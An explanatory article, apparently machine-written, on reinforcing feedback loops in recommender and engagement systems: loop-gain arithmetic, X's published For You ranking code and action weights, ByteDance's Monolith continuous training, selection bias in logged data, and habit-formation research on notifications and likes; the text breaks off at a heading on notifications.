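# Designed reinforcing feedback loops in recommender and engagement systems

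## What a reinforcing loop is and why platforms build one

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of an online service sees, such as the next video on TikTok, the posts at the top of a Facebook feed or the films on a Netflix home page. Most of these systems use engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The software uses past engagement to predict what a user will click or watch next, and it puts the items with the highest predictions first. It then records how the user reacts to those items and uses that data to make its next predictions, so its earlier predictions help shape the data behind later ones.

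A feedback loop is reinforcing when an effect strengthens its own cause, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a faint hum grows into a howl. In a balancing loop, the effect weakens its cause and the system settles, as when a thermostat shuts off the heating once the room is warm. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms don't mean good and bad. A reinforcing loop can spread an appeal for blood donors as readily as a rumour. Feeds contain both kinds of loop. Someone who has just watched forty cookery videos may well get bored and watch fewer, which is a balancing loop that engineers didn't have to build.

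### Loop gain

How strong a loop is depends on its gain, g, which is how much of a change returns after one trip round. Suppose a change to an app leads someone to watch one extra minute of video, and the recommender's response to that minute leads to another half minute. Then g is 0.5. The half minute brings a quarter of a minute, the quarter brings an eighth, and the total is

T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

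Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so the total is T = 1 + gT, which gives T = 1/(1 − g). The total is 2 minutes at g = 0.5 and 10 minutes at g = 0.9. At g = 1, every trip around the loop adds another full minute, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the one before.

The total rises steeply as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a minute to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five minutes. The same small product change can therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how strong the loop already was.

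Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same expression for the climate, but calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the total amplification. Roe warns that a reinforcing loop does not have to run away, contrary to common belief. When g is below 1, the loop multiplies the initial push and then stops. Even when g is above 1, some other process eventually limits the growth, such as the 24 hours a platform's user has in a day. The exact conditions for runaway growth depend on how one models the user.

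Roe also shows that the combined effect of separate loops is found by adding their gains, not the effects each has alone. In one of his examples, one feedback alone would turn a push of 1 into 1.5, and another alone would turn it into 2. Their loop gains are 1/3 and 1/2, so together they turn the push into 1/(1 − 5/6), which is 6. Measuring each loop with the other switched off and adding the extra amounts would give only 2.5. Platforms usually have several loops acting on the same viewing time, so it is easy to underestimate their combined effect in this way.

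### The parties and their loops

Users supply attention, and creators supply posts, videos and songs. Advertisers pay for a share of the attention. The recommender selects the items each user sees, and the company owns the recommender and employs the people who build it. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds to these groups the people an item is about, such as a community in a news story, who may never have used the platform.

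*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats the user, recommender and creator as one coupled system. The user's internal state changes according to x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)), where x(t) is the current state and y(t) is the content the recommender shows. The user's visible behaviour also depends on both. The recommender has access only to that behaviour, so what the company takes as evidence of a person's taste is partly evidence of what its own software showed them.

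Three loops connect these parties. In the learning loop, users' behaviour produces data, the data trains a predictive model, and a pipeline uses the model's predictions to pick and rank what users see next. Most of the data is implicit feedback, meaning that the company infers users' tastes from their behaviour instead of asking for ratings. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey answers because watch histories were orders of magnitude larger. Arvind Narayanan quotes them in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

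*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several points at which a recommendation can re-enter this loop. The recommendation can change the person, whose opinions may shift with the news they read. It can also change only the record of the person, as when someone watches what the feed offers and the system counts the minutes as a preference, even if their tastes have not changed. It can affect retraining, in which the model is updated on recent behaviour, because that behaviour doesn't show how users would have reacted to items the system held back. Finally, it can change who keeps using the system. The paper illustrates this with voice assistants that work worse for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using them, the next model can learn only from native speakers.

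The habit loop runs inside the user. A cue, such as a notification or an idle minute in a queue, prompts them to use the app, and using it brings a reward that makes the next cue more effective. Designers can strengthen the loop by making the reward unpredictable. The loop doesn't need machine learning, and an app with a purely chronological feed and a red badge on its icon already has one.

In the social loop, attention to a post encourages people to write more posts like it, which attract attention in turn. Narayanan mentions research in which US politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more notice. Luo, Sornette and Lera (2024), in *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions*, tried to separate viewers' effect on one another from the video's effect on them. They labelled the emotions in 92,412 live-chat messages from 397 YouTube streams,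 and in the streams' subtitles, and fitted a model in which an emotional message can arise spontaneously or be triggered by the video or by earlier messages. Other chatters drove emotional messages roughly four times as strongly as the video did. That ratio may be too high because subtitles stood in for the video. If viewers reacted to a goal that no commentator described, the burst of messages would have no matching subtitle, and the model could attribute it to chatters' influence on one another.

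The model in that study is a Hawkes process, in which every event raises the chance of further events for a while. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applies it to retweets. The key number is the branching factor, which is the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. This is the same quantity as loop gain. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), word of mouth therefore multiplies an outside push by 1/(1 − n), where n is the branching factor.

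*SIR-Hawkes* (2017) estimated this loop's gain, as a branching factor, by fitting a model to three collections of tweet cascades. In two of them, the distribution of branching factors peaked around 0.2, enough to turn an initial push of 1 into a total of 1.25. The third, of tweets about YouTube videos, had a second peak near 1.5, and a cascade like that grows until it runs short of new people to reach. Real cascades can therefore fall on either side of 1, but these estimates describe single posts on Twitter nearly a decade ago, so they are weak evidence about the gain of a whole feed today.

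The three loops also share parts. When someone sends a friend a video, that provides data for the model, a possible cue for the friend who gets the notification, and attention for the creator. Where the loops act on the same behaviour, their gains add as Roe describes.

### What companies and users get from them

Most large social platforms earn their money from advertisers, and users who stay longer see more advertisements. But a company cannot trace how showing one post to one person affects revenue six months later, whereas it can record a like or an abandoned video within seconds. Narayanan gives this as the reason almost every social media recommender optimizes for engagement, which serves as a proxy for goals the company cannot measure when the software picks a post. Such a proxy can fail. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected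 watch time after clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site.

Repeat use also benefits a company through retention, the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. An app that gains 100 new users a month levels off at 1,000 users if 90% of its users stay from each month to the next, and at 2,000 if 95% stay. The calculation has the same form as the one for loop gain, 100/(1 − 0.9) against 100/(1 − 0.95), and it explains why a company will work hard to raise an already high retention rate by a few percentage points.

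More use also gives platforms more data, which helps them match people to items. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, summarise research in which personalisation raised clicks, purchases and time spent, partly by saving people the effort of searching. The matching is still poor for any one post, but it is very valuable over billions of posts. In 2023 Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

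Companies evaluate a change with an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives one group of users the changed product, leaves another group on the existing one, and compares their behaviour. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance comes from the change. The result can depend on how long the test runs. Facebook found that showing more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a company that judged the change after two weeks would have strengthened its habit loop but reduced user retention. A/B tests also assume that one user's behaviour does not affect another's, which is not true in the social loop.

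These loops also benefit users. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it started ranking feeds, people were missing 70% of the posts in them, so the order mattered. Recommenders are also good at finding things that no single account would supply. Narayanan lives in Princeton, New jersey, which is too small to support an account about its restaurants, but TikTok can combine an interest in Princeton with an interest in food. Habit loops can be useful when the person has chosen the activity. Someone who has decided to practise Spanish or take up running may be glad of a daily reminder, even though they would resent the same mechanism in a slot-machine game.

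### Designed loops and unintended effects

A company designed a loop if someone chose to feed an output back in as an input, whether or not anyone wanted everything the loop then produced.

The evidence for intent comes from product documents, stated objectives and code, which vary in strength. A company can publish a statement of purpose whether or not it is true. Code shows which behaviour the software rewards, but seldom why an engineer chose it. Internal documents come closest to people's reasons, but the public tends to see them through leaks and lawsuits, which favour the embarrassing ones. Outcomes alone are the weakest evidence. Narayanan gives the example of online advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus. They are almost certainly the result of software that maximises clicks in a market where one click per thousand views counts as success, even though they look malicious.

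The YouTube researchers' account of why they trained on watches plainly describes a designed loop. Facebook's history is less clear-cut. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of the likes, comments, reshares and other reactions that its models predicted. The stated goal was to show less from media and brands and more from friends and family. Leaked documents showed that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, presumably, in Narayanan's reading, so that the software could find posts with viral potential and push them further. That part of the system was a reinforcing loop by design. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and divisive posts were gaining reach. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high.

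This sequence could have happened without anyone at Facebook wanting outrage. But the company knew about the effect from 2019 on, so "unintended" is a weaker excuse for whatever it chose to keep after that. Early in 2021, its staff built a model to demote posts that surveyed users had judged "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version instead.

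An experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang on a large short-video platform is the best example of an effect that plainly ran against the aim. The platform wanted people to go to bed, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. It did this only for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

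The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The campaign acted as forced exploration (showing items the model is unsure about in order to learn how users respond). Later updates used those responses, and the feeds then carried more celebrity content. The rise itself is hard to dispute because the experiment was randomised. The explanation is less certain because it rests on logs of how the feeds changed and on which users responded most. If it is right, the campaign failed because the loop worked as its engineers intended and learned what people would watch.

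### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

People often describe the harms of these loops as "echo chambers", a term Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001, or "filter bubbles", which Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. Neither term has a settled meaning. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) collected definitions ranging from Pariser's "a unique universe of information for each of us" to the average political slant of the videos on a YouTube home page. They propose studying what users engage with, what users see and what users think, and the causal links between these, instead.

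In those terms, the filter bubble idea is a claim about the link from engagement to exposure, namely that the recommender responds to a user's choices by narrowing what that user sees. An echo chamber, as De Pasquale and colleagues define it, is an environment in which a user encounters only beliefs and opinions aligned with their own. This definition also concerns exposure but doesn't specify a cause, and a user's friends and subscriptions can produce an echo chamber without any recommender. The fear behind both terms is that exposure also changes what people think and that they then choose even more narrowly, and the loop closes only if both of these happen.

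The evidence for the links is uneven. Researchers have shown that automated accounts that watch partisan videos tend to be recommended more of them, as recommenders are designed to do. Experiments with political advertising and cable news have found small changes in opinion, and people's preference for information they agree with seems weak on average. Weak links matter because the gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its links. If each of the three links passed on half of a change, measured on a common scale, one trip around the loop would return an eighth of the original change, and an initial change of 1 would eventually grow to about 1.14.

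Stray and colleagues expect these loops to level off as users run out of hours or hear other views from friends and family. They also point out that the company's software directly sets only one link in the loop, and the rest depend on psychology and society. But most of this evidence averages over many people and short periods. A recommender that barely changes most users could still change a few a lot, or change many slowly over years of similar material. Existing studies would probably miss both effects.

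## How a feed learns from the behaviour it produces

X has published much of the code that uses people's engagement to choose what they see next. The company first released recommendation code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In January 2026 it published code for the newer system behind For You, the app's default feed, and it has since expanded that release several times. In each cycle of the loop, the software retrieves candidate posts, predicts how the user would act on each one, combines those predictions into a ranking score, serves the highest-scoring posts, logs the user's response, and retrains its models on the log.

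### Finding candidates

X cannot score every post for every user, so it first cuts millions of posts down to a few thousand. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code, these come from two sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, a machine-learning system, searches the rest of the site.

Phoenix searches for posts using two neural networks. One turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns each post into a matching list, v. The system calculates the dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, which is large when the two lists follow a similar pattern, and keeps the posts with the highest results. In *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a developer's walk-through of the May version, nisalrenuja explains that the code scales every v to a length of 1, so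 a post can't rank highly just because its numbers are large.

Before scoring, filters drop posts the user wrote or has already seen, posts past an age limit, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Because the feed won't repeat a post the user enjoyed, the loop has to work through similar ones and therefore strengthens kinds of content within one person's feed rather than single posts.

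### Predicting actions and weighing them

Phoenix's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and xAI adapted it from its language model Grok-1. While a chatbot's transformer predicts the next word in a sequence, this one takes in a sequence of the user's past actions (up to 128 in the May code) followed by the candidate posts, and predicts the probability that the user will take various actions on each post, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. xAI's guide lists 15 such actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60.

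In this design, behaviour affects the feed by two routes. A like enters the history that the model takes as input, so it can alter the user's next feed without retraining. The same like can later become a training example and change the model itself, and therefore the feeds of people who behave similarly. Even the first route has a short delay. JOPR found that X stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and someone who refreshes within that time usually gets a feed from the same pool.

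The ranking score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight that X gives it. Antipov's Russian-language article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists the weights that X published in August. The table applies four of them to two posts with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Post A | Post B |
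|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| **Score** | | **0.032** | **0.069** |

Post B scores much higher than post A, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like A and half as likely to reject it. Nearly all of B's score comes from replies.

The largest weight in the August code is −234, for reporting a post. Many people divided this by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a comment to the code explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. X also explained that reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes. At those rates, the report term subtracts less than half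 of what the like term adds.

People at X choose the weights, and retraining doesn't change them. The model estimates what a user will do, while the weights reflect how much the company wants each action. X evidently wants conversation, since a reply counts ten times as much as a like. JOPR found that the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post when the user and the poster follow each other. A friend's post that looks likely to start an exchange therefore gets a large boost, and the exchange then gives both people a reason to return.

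The weights can change within months. Mick, an X user who read the early December release with AI help, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and presented this as a stiffer penalty. But the weight on a like rose proportionally more over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell slightly relative to a like, from 86 times its weight to 79 times. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, these posts would get no credit for predicted replies, but one switch for this is missing from the public code, so it may not be active.

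### Limits on repetition

The transformer scores each candidate without any information about the others. A post therefore gets the same score in any batch, so scores can be safely stored and reused. However, if five cookery posts rank above a sixth, the model can't lower the sixth's score to account for them, so any variety has to come from rules that X applies after the sum.

The best documented of these limits repeated authors. An author's top post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula

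m = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of posts by the same author that already rank higher. The rule stops one prolific account from filling the feed, but it does nothing about ten cookery posts from ten different accounts. A separate step handles some of that by reordering the top posts so that similar ones are less likely to sit together, at some cost in predicted engagement.

X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. By JOPR's account, it then selects 50 posts and shows about 35, because the final checks for spam and other violations remove some. xAI writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and the transformer does estimate relevance from engagement history alone. But the weights, the author rule and the 0.75 multiplier are still set by hand, and they have a lot of influence over which posts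 users see.

### What X withheld

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes a March 2023 post in which Elon Musk, X's owner, promised that open code would let anyone interested work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would probably show users. The January 2026 release fell well short of that. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a media research institute in Hamburg, noted that the action weights, the training data and the final model all appeared to be missing, although PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) had called the release the complete source code a week earlier. Without the weights, readers could tell that X added up predicted likes and replies, but not how much a reply counted relative to a like.

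Musk had promised a new version every four weeks, but the next major one took nearly four months. In May, xAI added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone could run. However, Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code that assembles the feed referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a module that xAI had left out.

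X filled that gap on 13 August, when it published the weights along with the code that trains and serves Phoenix. The codebase grew roughly 10 to 15 times, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, but they still cannot run the production model. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments. According to the anonymous guide *What's missing*, it withheld Phoenix's live parameters, its search indexes, the advertising auction and the code that builds a user's action history, among other things.

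The missing parameters matter because a transformer's code specifies only how to combine numbers. Training supplies the numbers, so two copies of the same program can produce very different feeds. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz-HBI comment, argued that this makes the new code less revealing than Twitter's older code, in which a reader could find political preferences written out. In Wiedemann's view, a model trained on attention will favour angry and populist posts without being programmed to, because they get quick reactions. The mechanism is plausible, but Wiedemann offered it as expert opinion, without a measurement. The weights that X later published also complicate it, since a post that provokes replies can also lead people to mute its author, which has a weight of −58.8. Reading the code can't show which effect is stronger, and nobody outside the company can confirm that its servers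 run the published version.

### How Monolith shortened the loop

The action history lets X's feed react quickly, but the model changes only when the company retrains it. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, TikTok's creator, built to retrain models almost continuously. The paper names BytePlus Recommend, a service for other businesses, as the product that uses the system, so it is not evidence of how TikTok's own feed works.

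In batch training, the older method, a company collects logs until it has enough, trains a new model on them and then deploys it. Meanwhile, the feed relies on outdated data about its users. Liu and colleagues argue that a person's interests can change from one minute to the next, and they designed Monolith to train on events as they arrive.

One stream of data carries users' actions, such as clicks and likes. Another carries features, which are the facts the system had about the user and the item when it made the recommendation. A program matches the two by a key unique to each request and writes out a training example, which records that a user saw an item and whether they clicked. Because someone may buy a product days after seeing it, the program keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk, so it can still match them to late actions.

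Unclicked items in a feed can outnumber clicked ones by orders of magnitude, so Monolith keeps only a sample of the unclicked ones for training. This makes clicks look more common than they are, and the system has to correct for it when it serves predictions. Suppose users click 1 item in 100, and the system keeps 1 in 10 of the other 99. The model then trains on about 10 unclicked items for each click and predicts a click rate of about 9%. Multiplying the predicted odds of a click by 0.1, the fraction kept, brings the prediction back to 1%.

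The updated model then has to reach the servers that rank items, which is difficult because it takes up several terabytes and those servers can't stop working. Most of the model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that each belong to one user, item or other feature. Only a small fraction of them change in any minute, so Monolith sends just those, and what it has recorded about a person or video can change within minutes. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, Monolith has to send about 400 megabytes. The parameters that all users share, which turn those records into predictions, change more slowly, and Monolith updates them once a day, overnight.

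Liu and colleagues tested whether more frequent updates improved a model's predictions, using seven days of logged advertising clicks from a public Criteo dataset. They trained the model on the first five days, then split the last two into pieces and tested it on each piece before training on it. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked item a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing would score 50%. A model that wasn't updated after the fifth day scored about 79.43%. The average was 79.66% with updates about every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. Updates about every five hours gave most of the gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly added only 0.02 percentage points.

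The paper also reports a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, the AUC of the continuously trained version was between 14% and 18% higher than that of the batch-trained one. The paper concludes that the interval between updates should be as short as possible. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the live test didn't compare minutes with hours, and the test that did vary the interval showed little further gain from intervals shorter than one hour.

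The Criteo test also leaves out the feedback loop. The ads in its dataset had already appeared, so better predictions couldn't change what anyone saw or did next. The test only measures how much fresh data helps a model predict behaviour.

### A feed with fixed tastes

Suppose a user's tastes never change, and they click 12% of the cooking posts and 10% of the news posts in their feed. The feed has 1,000 slots per round, initially split evenly between the two topics. After each round, the system divides the next round's slots between the topics in proportion to their clicks.

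In the first round, the cooking posts get 60 clicks and the news posts get 50. Cooking therefore receives 60/110 of the next round's slots, or 54.5%. In general, if cooking has a share s, its odds in the next round are

0.12s / 0.10(1 − s) = 1.2 × s/(1 − s)

so the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 every round. They start at 1 and reach 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19 after ten updates, which is a share of 86%.

| Updates | Cooking's share of slots | Total clicks per 1,000 slots |
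|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 111 |
| 5 | 71% | 114 |
| 10 | 86% | 117 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 119 |

After ten updates, news has lost almost three quarters of its space, and the company has gained seven clicks per 1,000 slots. In an A/B test, that would count as an improvement of more than 6%. The user's preferences have not drifted. If seeing more cooking made them like it more, its share would rise faster. A slight, constant difference in taste has made the feed lopsided because each round starts from the result of the last one. Each round adds the same amount to the log odds, and earlier additions don't fade, so this loop has a gain of exactly 1.

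A system like Monolith speeds up this loop by retraining more often, since the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 per round however long a round lasts. If the company retrains once a day, the feed takes ten days to reach 86%, and if it retrains every five minutes, the feed could get there in under an hour. In practice, chance would make the second case less predictable, because someone who sees 50 posts in five minutes will click only five or six of them.

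In the round after the tenth update, the user sees 1,000 posts and clicks 103 about cooking and 14 about news. Divided by the number of posts shown on each topic, those clicks give rates of 12% for cooking and 10% for news. The click counts in the log are misleading by this stage, because on their own they suggest that the user likes cooking more than seven times as much as news. X's model predicts the chance of a click on a post that the user sees, so its predictions need not contain this error.

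Even with correct estimates, a ranker that sorted strictly by the chance of a click would put every cooking post above every news post, and cooking's share would reach 100% in a single round. Real predictions vary from post to post, so an unusually interesting news story could still rank above a dull recipe. But the average news post would lose its place even sooner than in the example.

### What the log leaves out

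A deeper problem is that the log contains responses only to what the system showed. Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the way the data was selected distorts it. If the feed stops showing news and an election then makes the user want news, the log won't show the change, because the user has had none to choose or reject.

Selection bias makes a model's underestimates harder to correct than its overestimates. When the model overrates an item, the system shows it, people ignore it, and the next update lowers the estimate. An underrated item isn't shown, so no responses arrive to correct the error. Suppose a new user with the same tastes sees 50 posts of each kind. The expected number of clicks on cooking is six, a rate of 12%, but there is about a 27% chance of four or fewer, a rate of 8% or less. If that happens and the observed rate for news matches its true rate of 10%,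 a strict ranker will show only news from then on. It will keep collecting good evidence about news but none about cooking, so its estimate for cooking will stay at 8% or below for as long as it works this way.

Luo, Yao and Zhang's bedtime experiment probably exposed an error of this kind in a real feed, which had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos.

Engineers can correct for uneven exposure if they know the probability that the system showed each item. They divide each click by that probability, so clicks on rarely shown items count for more. In the feed that is 86% cooking, the 14 clicks on news become 14/0.139, or about 100, and the 103 clicks on cooking become 103/0.861, or about 120, which restores the ratio of 10 to 12. Monolith's correction for the unclicked items it discards uses the same principle, and works because the engineers know what fraction they kept.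 But if the system never shows an item, there are no clicks to scale up. A ranker that always picks the highest scores gives every item below the cutoff a zero probability of being shown.

X's pipeline narrows the set of posts a person can react to more than once. Retrieval keeps only a few thousand posts, ranking keeps only 50, and someone who closes the app after ten never reacts to the rest. X also limits the evidence on purpose. Antipov reports that a "not interested" or a complaint affects ranking only if the post reached the person through their home feed. The rule protects authors from groups that share a link to a post and report it together, but it also means that this evidence covers only posts the feed chose to show.

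The August code collects some responses that the ranking alone would not. JOPR found a rule that can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth slot. This form of exploration gives unknown authors a chance. It helps less with the user whose feed has filled up with cooking, because the post must already be among that user's candidates, and Phoenix picks candidates that resemble what the user has engaged with before.

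## How apps build the habit of coming back

A feed can learn only from people who open it, so apps also use notifications, streaks and endlessly scrolling pages to bring users back and keep them there. Designers often explain these features with two models, one by BJ Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford University, and one by Nir Eyal, who writes about product design.

### The Fogg and Hook models

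In *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009), Fogg proposed that people act when they have enough motivation, find the action easy enough, and get a prompt at that moment. He plotted motivation against ease, with a curve dividing the combinations that lead to action from those that don't. The curve slopes downwards because an easier action needs less motivation. Few people badly want to see the next video in a queue, but if watching it takes no effort, a faint interest is enough. Designers who follow Fogg therefore put a lot of work into removing taps, logins and waiting times.

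Neither axis has a unit, so designers can't use the model to predict whether a particular notification will work. It is more useful as a checklist for finding out why people aren't doing what a designer hoped.

Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) arranges similar parts in a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. When a phone buzzes because someone has commented on the user's photo, the buzz is the trigger and opening the app is the action. The comment is a variable reward, meaning that the user can't predict its timing or size. It might be a compliment from an old friend or a single emoji from a stranger. The user then replies, follows someone or posts another photo. Eyal calls this investment because it makes the next visit more worthwhile. It often sets up the next trigger as well, since comments on a new photo can make the phone buzz again.

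Investment completes the loop. According to Eyal, after enough rounds an internal trigger such as boredom or loneliness replaces the notification, and people open the app unprompted.

Eyal based the model on what successful products had in common, but many failed apps also sent notifications and awarded badges. Psychology experiments and trials of single features provide better evidence for the individual steps.

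### Why unpredictable rewards hold people

Learning theorists start from the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. In the simplest model, each experience shifts the expectation by a fraction of that error:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r is the actual reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Someone who expects 10 likes and gets 20 has an error of +10, and if α is 0.1, they expect 11 next time. If every post gets 20 likes, the error shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and eventually 20 likes are no surprise. If posts get either 0 or 40 likes at random, the expectation also settles around 20, but every post gets about 20 likes more or fewer than expected.

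In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved much like this error. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light had reliably preceded the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. A notification sound could become exciting in the same way, because it predicts a reward.

The expectation ends up at 20 for both a variable reward and a steady one, because the good and bad surprises cancel out, so the formula doesn't explain why the variable reward should attract people more. But variability does make a behaviour slower to stop. If every check of an app turned up something new, one empty check would suggest that something had changed. If only one check in five does, ten checks in a row will be empty about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the user has little reason to conclude that the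 rewards have stopped. Laboratory animals also keep pressing a lever for longer after the food stops if it used to come unpredictably.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner also showed that the type of reward schedule affects how quickly animals respond. On a variable-ratio schedule, such as a slot machine's, a reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses, so responding faster brings more rewards. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time, and responses before then earn nothing. Animals respond quickly on the first schedule and more slowly, though steadily, on the second.

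An email inbox mostly follows an interval schedule, because checking it more often doesn't make messages arrive sooner. A recommended feed is closer to a ratio schedule, because every swipe brings another item that might be good. The popular comparison between phones and slot machines therefore fits TikTok better than it fits a messaging app.

### When the cue is enough

Repetition can eventually make the reward less important. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit as an action repeated for rewards so often that it becomes automatic and persists even when it conflicts with the person's goals. Psychologists test for this by making the reward worse. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at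 the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, though they could tell it was bad. In a meeting room, where the usual cues were missing, they ate less of the stale popcorn.

Habits of this kind take weeks or months to form. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to repeat a new daily behaviour, such as drinking water after breakfast, and rate how automatic it felt. Among those whose ratings followed a clear learning curve, the behaviour took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, with a range from 18 to 254.

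Most phone use already seems to start without a prompt from the phone. For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?* (2021), Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou fitted 37 people with small cameras and recorded 1,130 occasions on which they used their phones. Notifications started 11% of these, and the participants started the other 89% themselves. This fits Eyal's idea of internal triggers, although some of the self-started occasions were surely deliberate, such as looking up a train.

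### Likes and the timing of posts

A like can reward a user for posting, so it should affect how soon they post again. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues tested this in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), using more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of them used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

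The researchers adapted a theory of how fast rats press levers. Someone who posts again quickly pays a high effort cost, while someone who waits misses the likes they could have been collecting. In the simplest version of the theory, the effort cost is C/τ and the cost of waiting is Rτ, where τ is the time between posts, C is how much the person minds the effort and R is their average rate of reward. The total cost is lowest when

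τ = √(C/R)

so a person whose posts earn four times as much should wait half as long. People don't know R in advance. In the researchers' model, they learn it from prediction errors and adjust their pace as they go.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which each person posts at a constant pace. They waited about eight hours (18%) less between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. These figures alone can't establish that likes caused the change. Someone on holiday might take better photos, post more of them and get more likes for reasons unrelated to learning.

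Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers set the numbers. Posts received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the lower-like half, so likes did affect posting, but not by much. The average post in the higher-like half received more than three times as many likes, and the square-root rule would predict a far larger change in pace. The session may have been too short for people to adapt fully.

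Turner and colleagues added habit to the model and fitted it to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best of their seven models combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes, and it fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Habit had more influence on frequent posters. They were also less likely to slow down after a post did worse than expected, so once an app had built the habit, disappointing results could have little effect on how often they posted.

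However, users' reliance on habit is only weakly linked to how often they post. The correlation in the main sample was about 0.11, so reliance on habit accounts for only about 1% of the variation in posting frequency. Turner and colleagues also found no relationship between reliance on habit and wellbeing. The median user averaged only about one like per post, so many users had little reward to learn from. Both studies measured posting, but people spend most of their time on social media reading and watching, which leaves no public record.

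### Notifications

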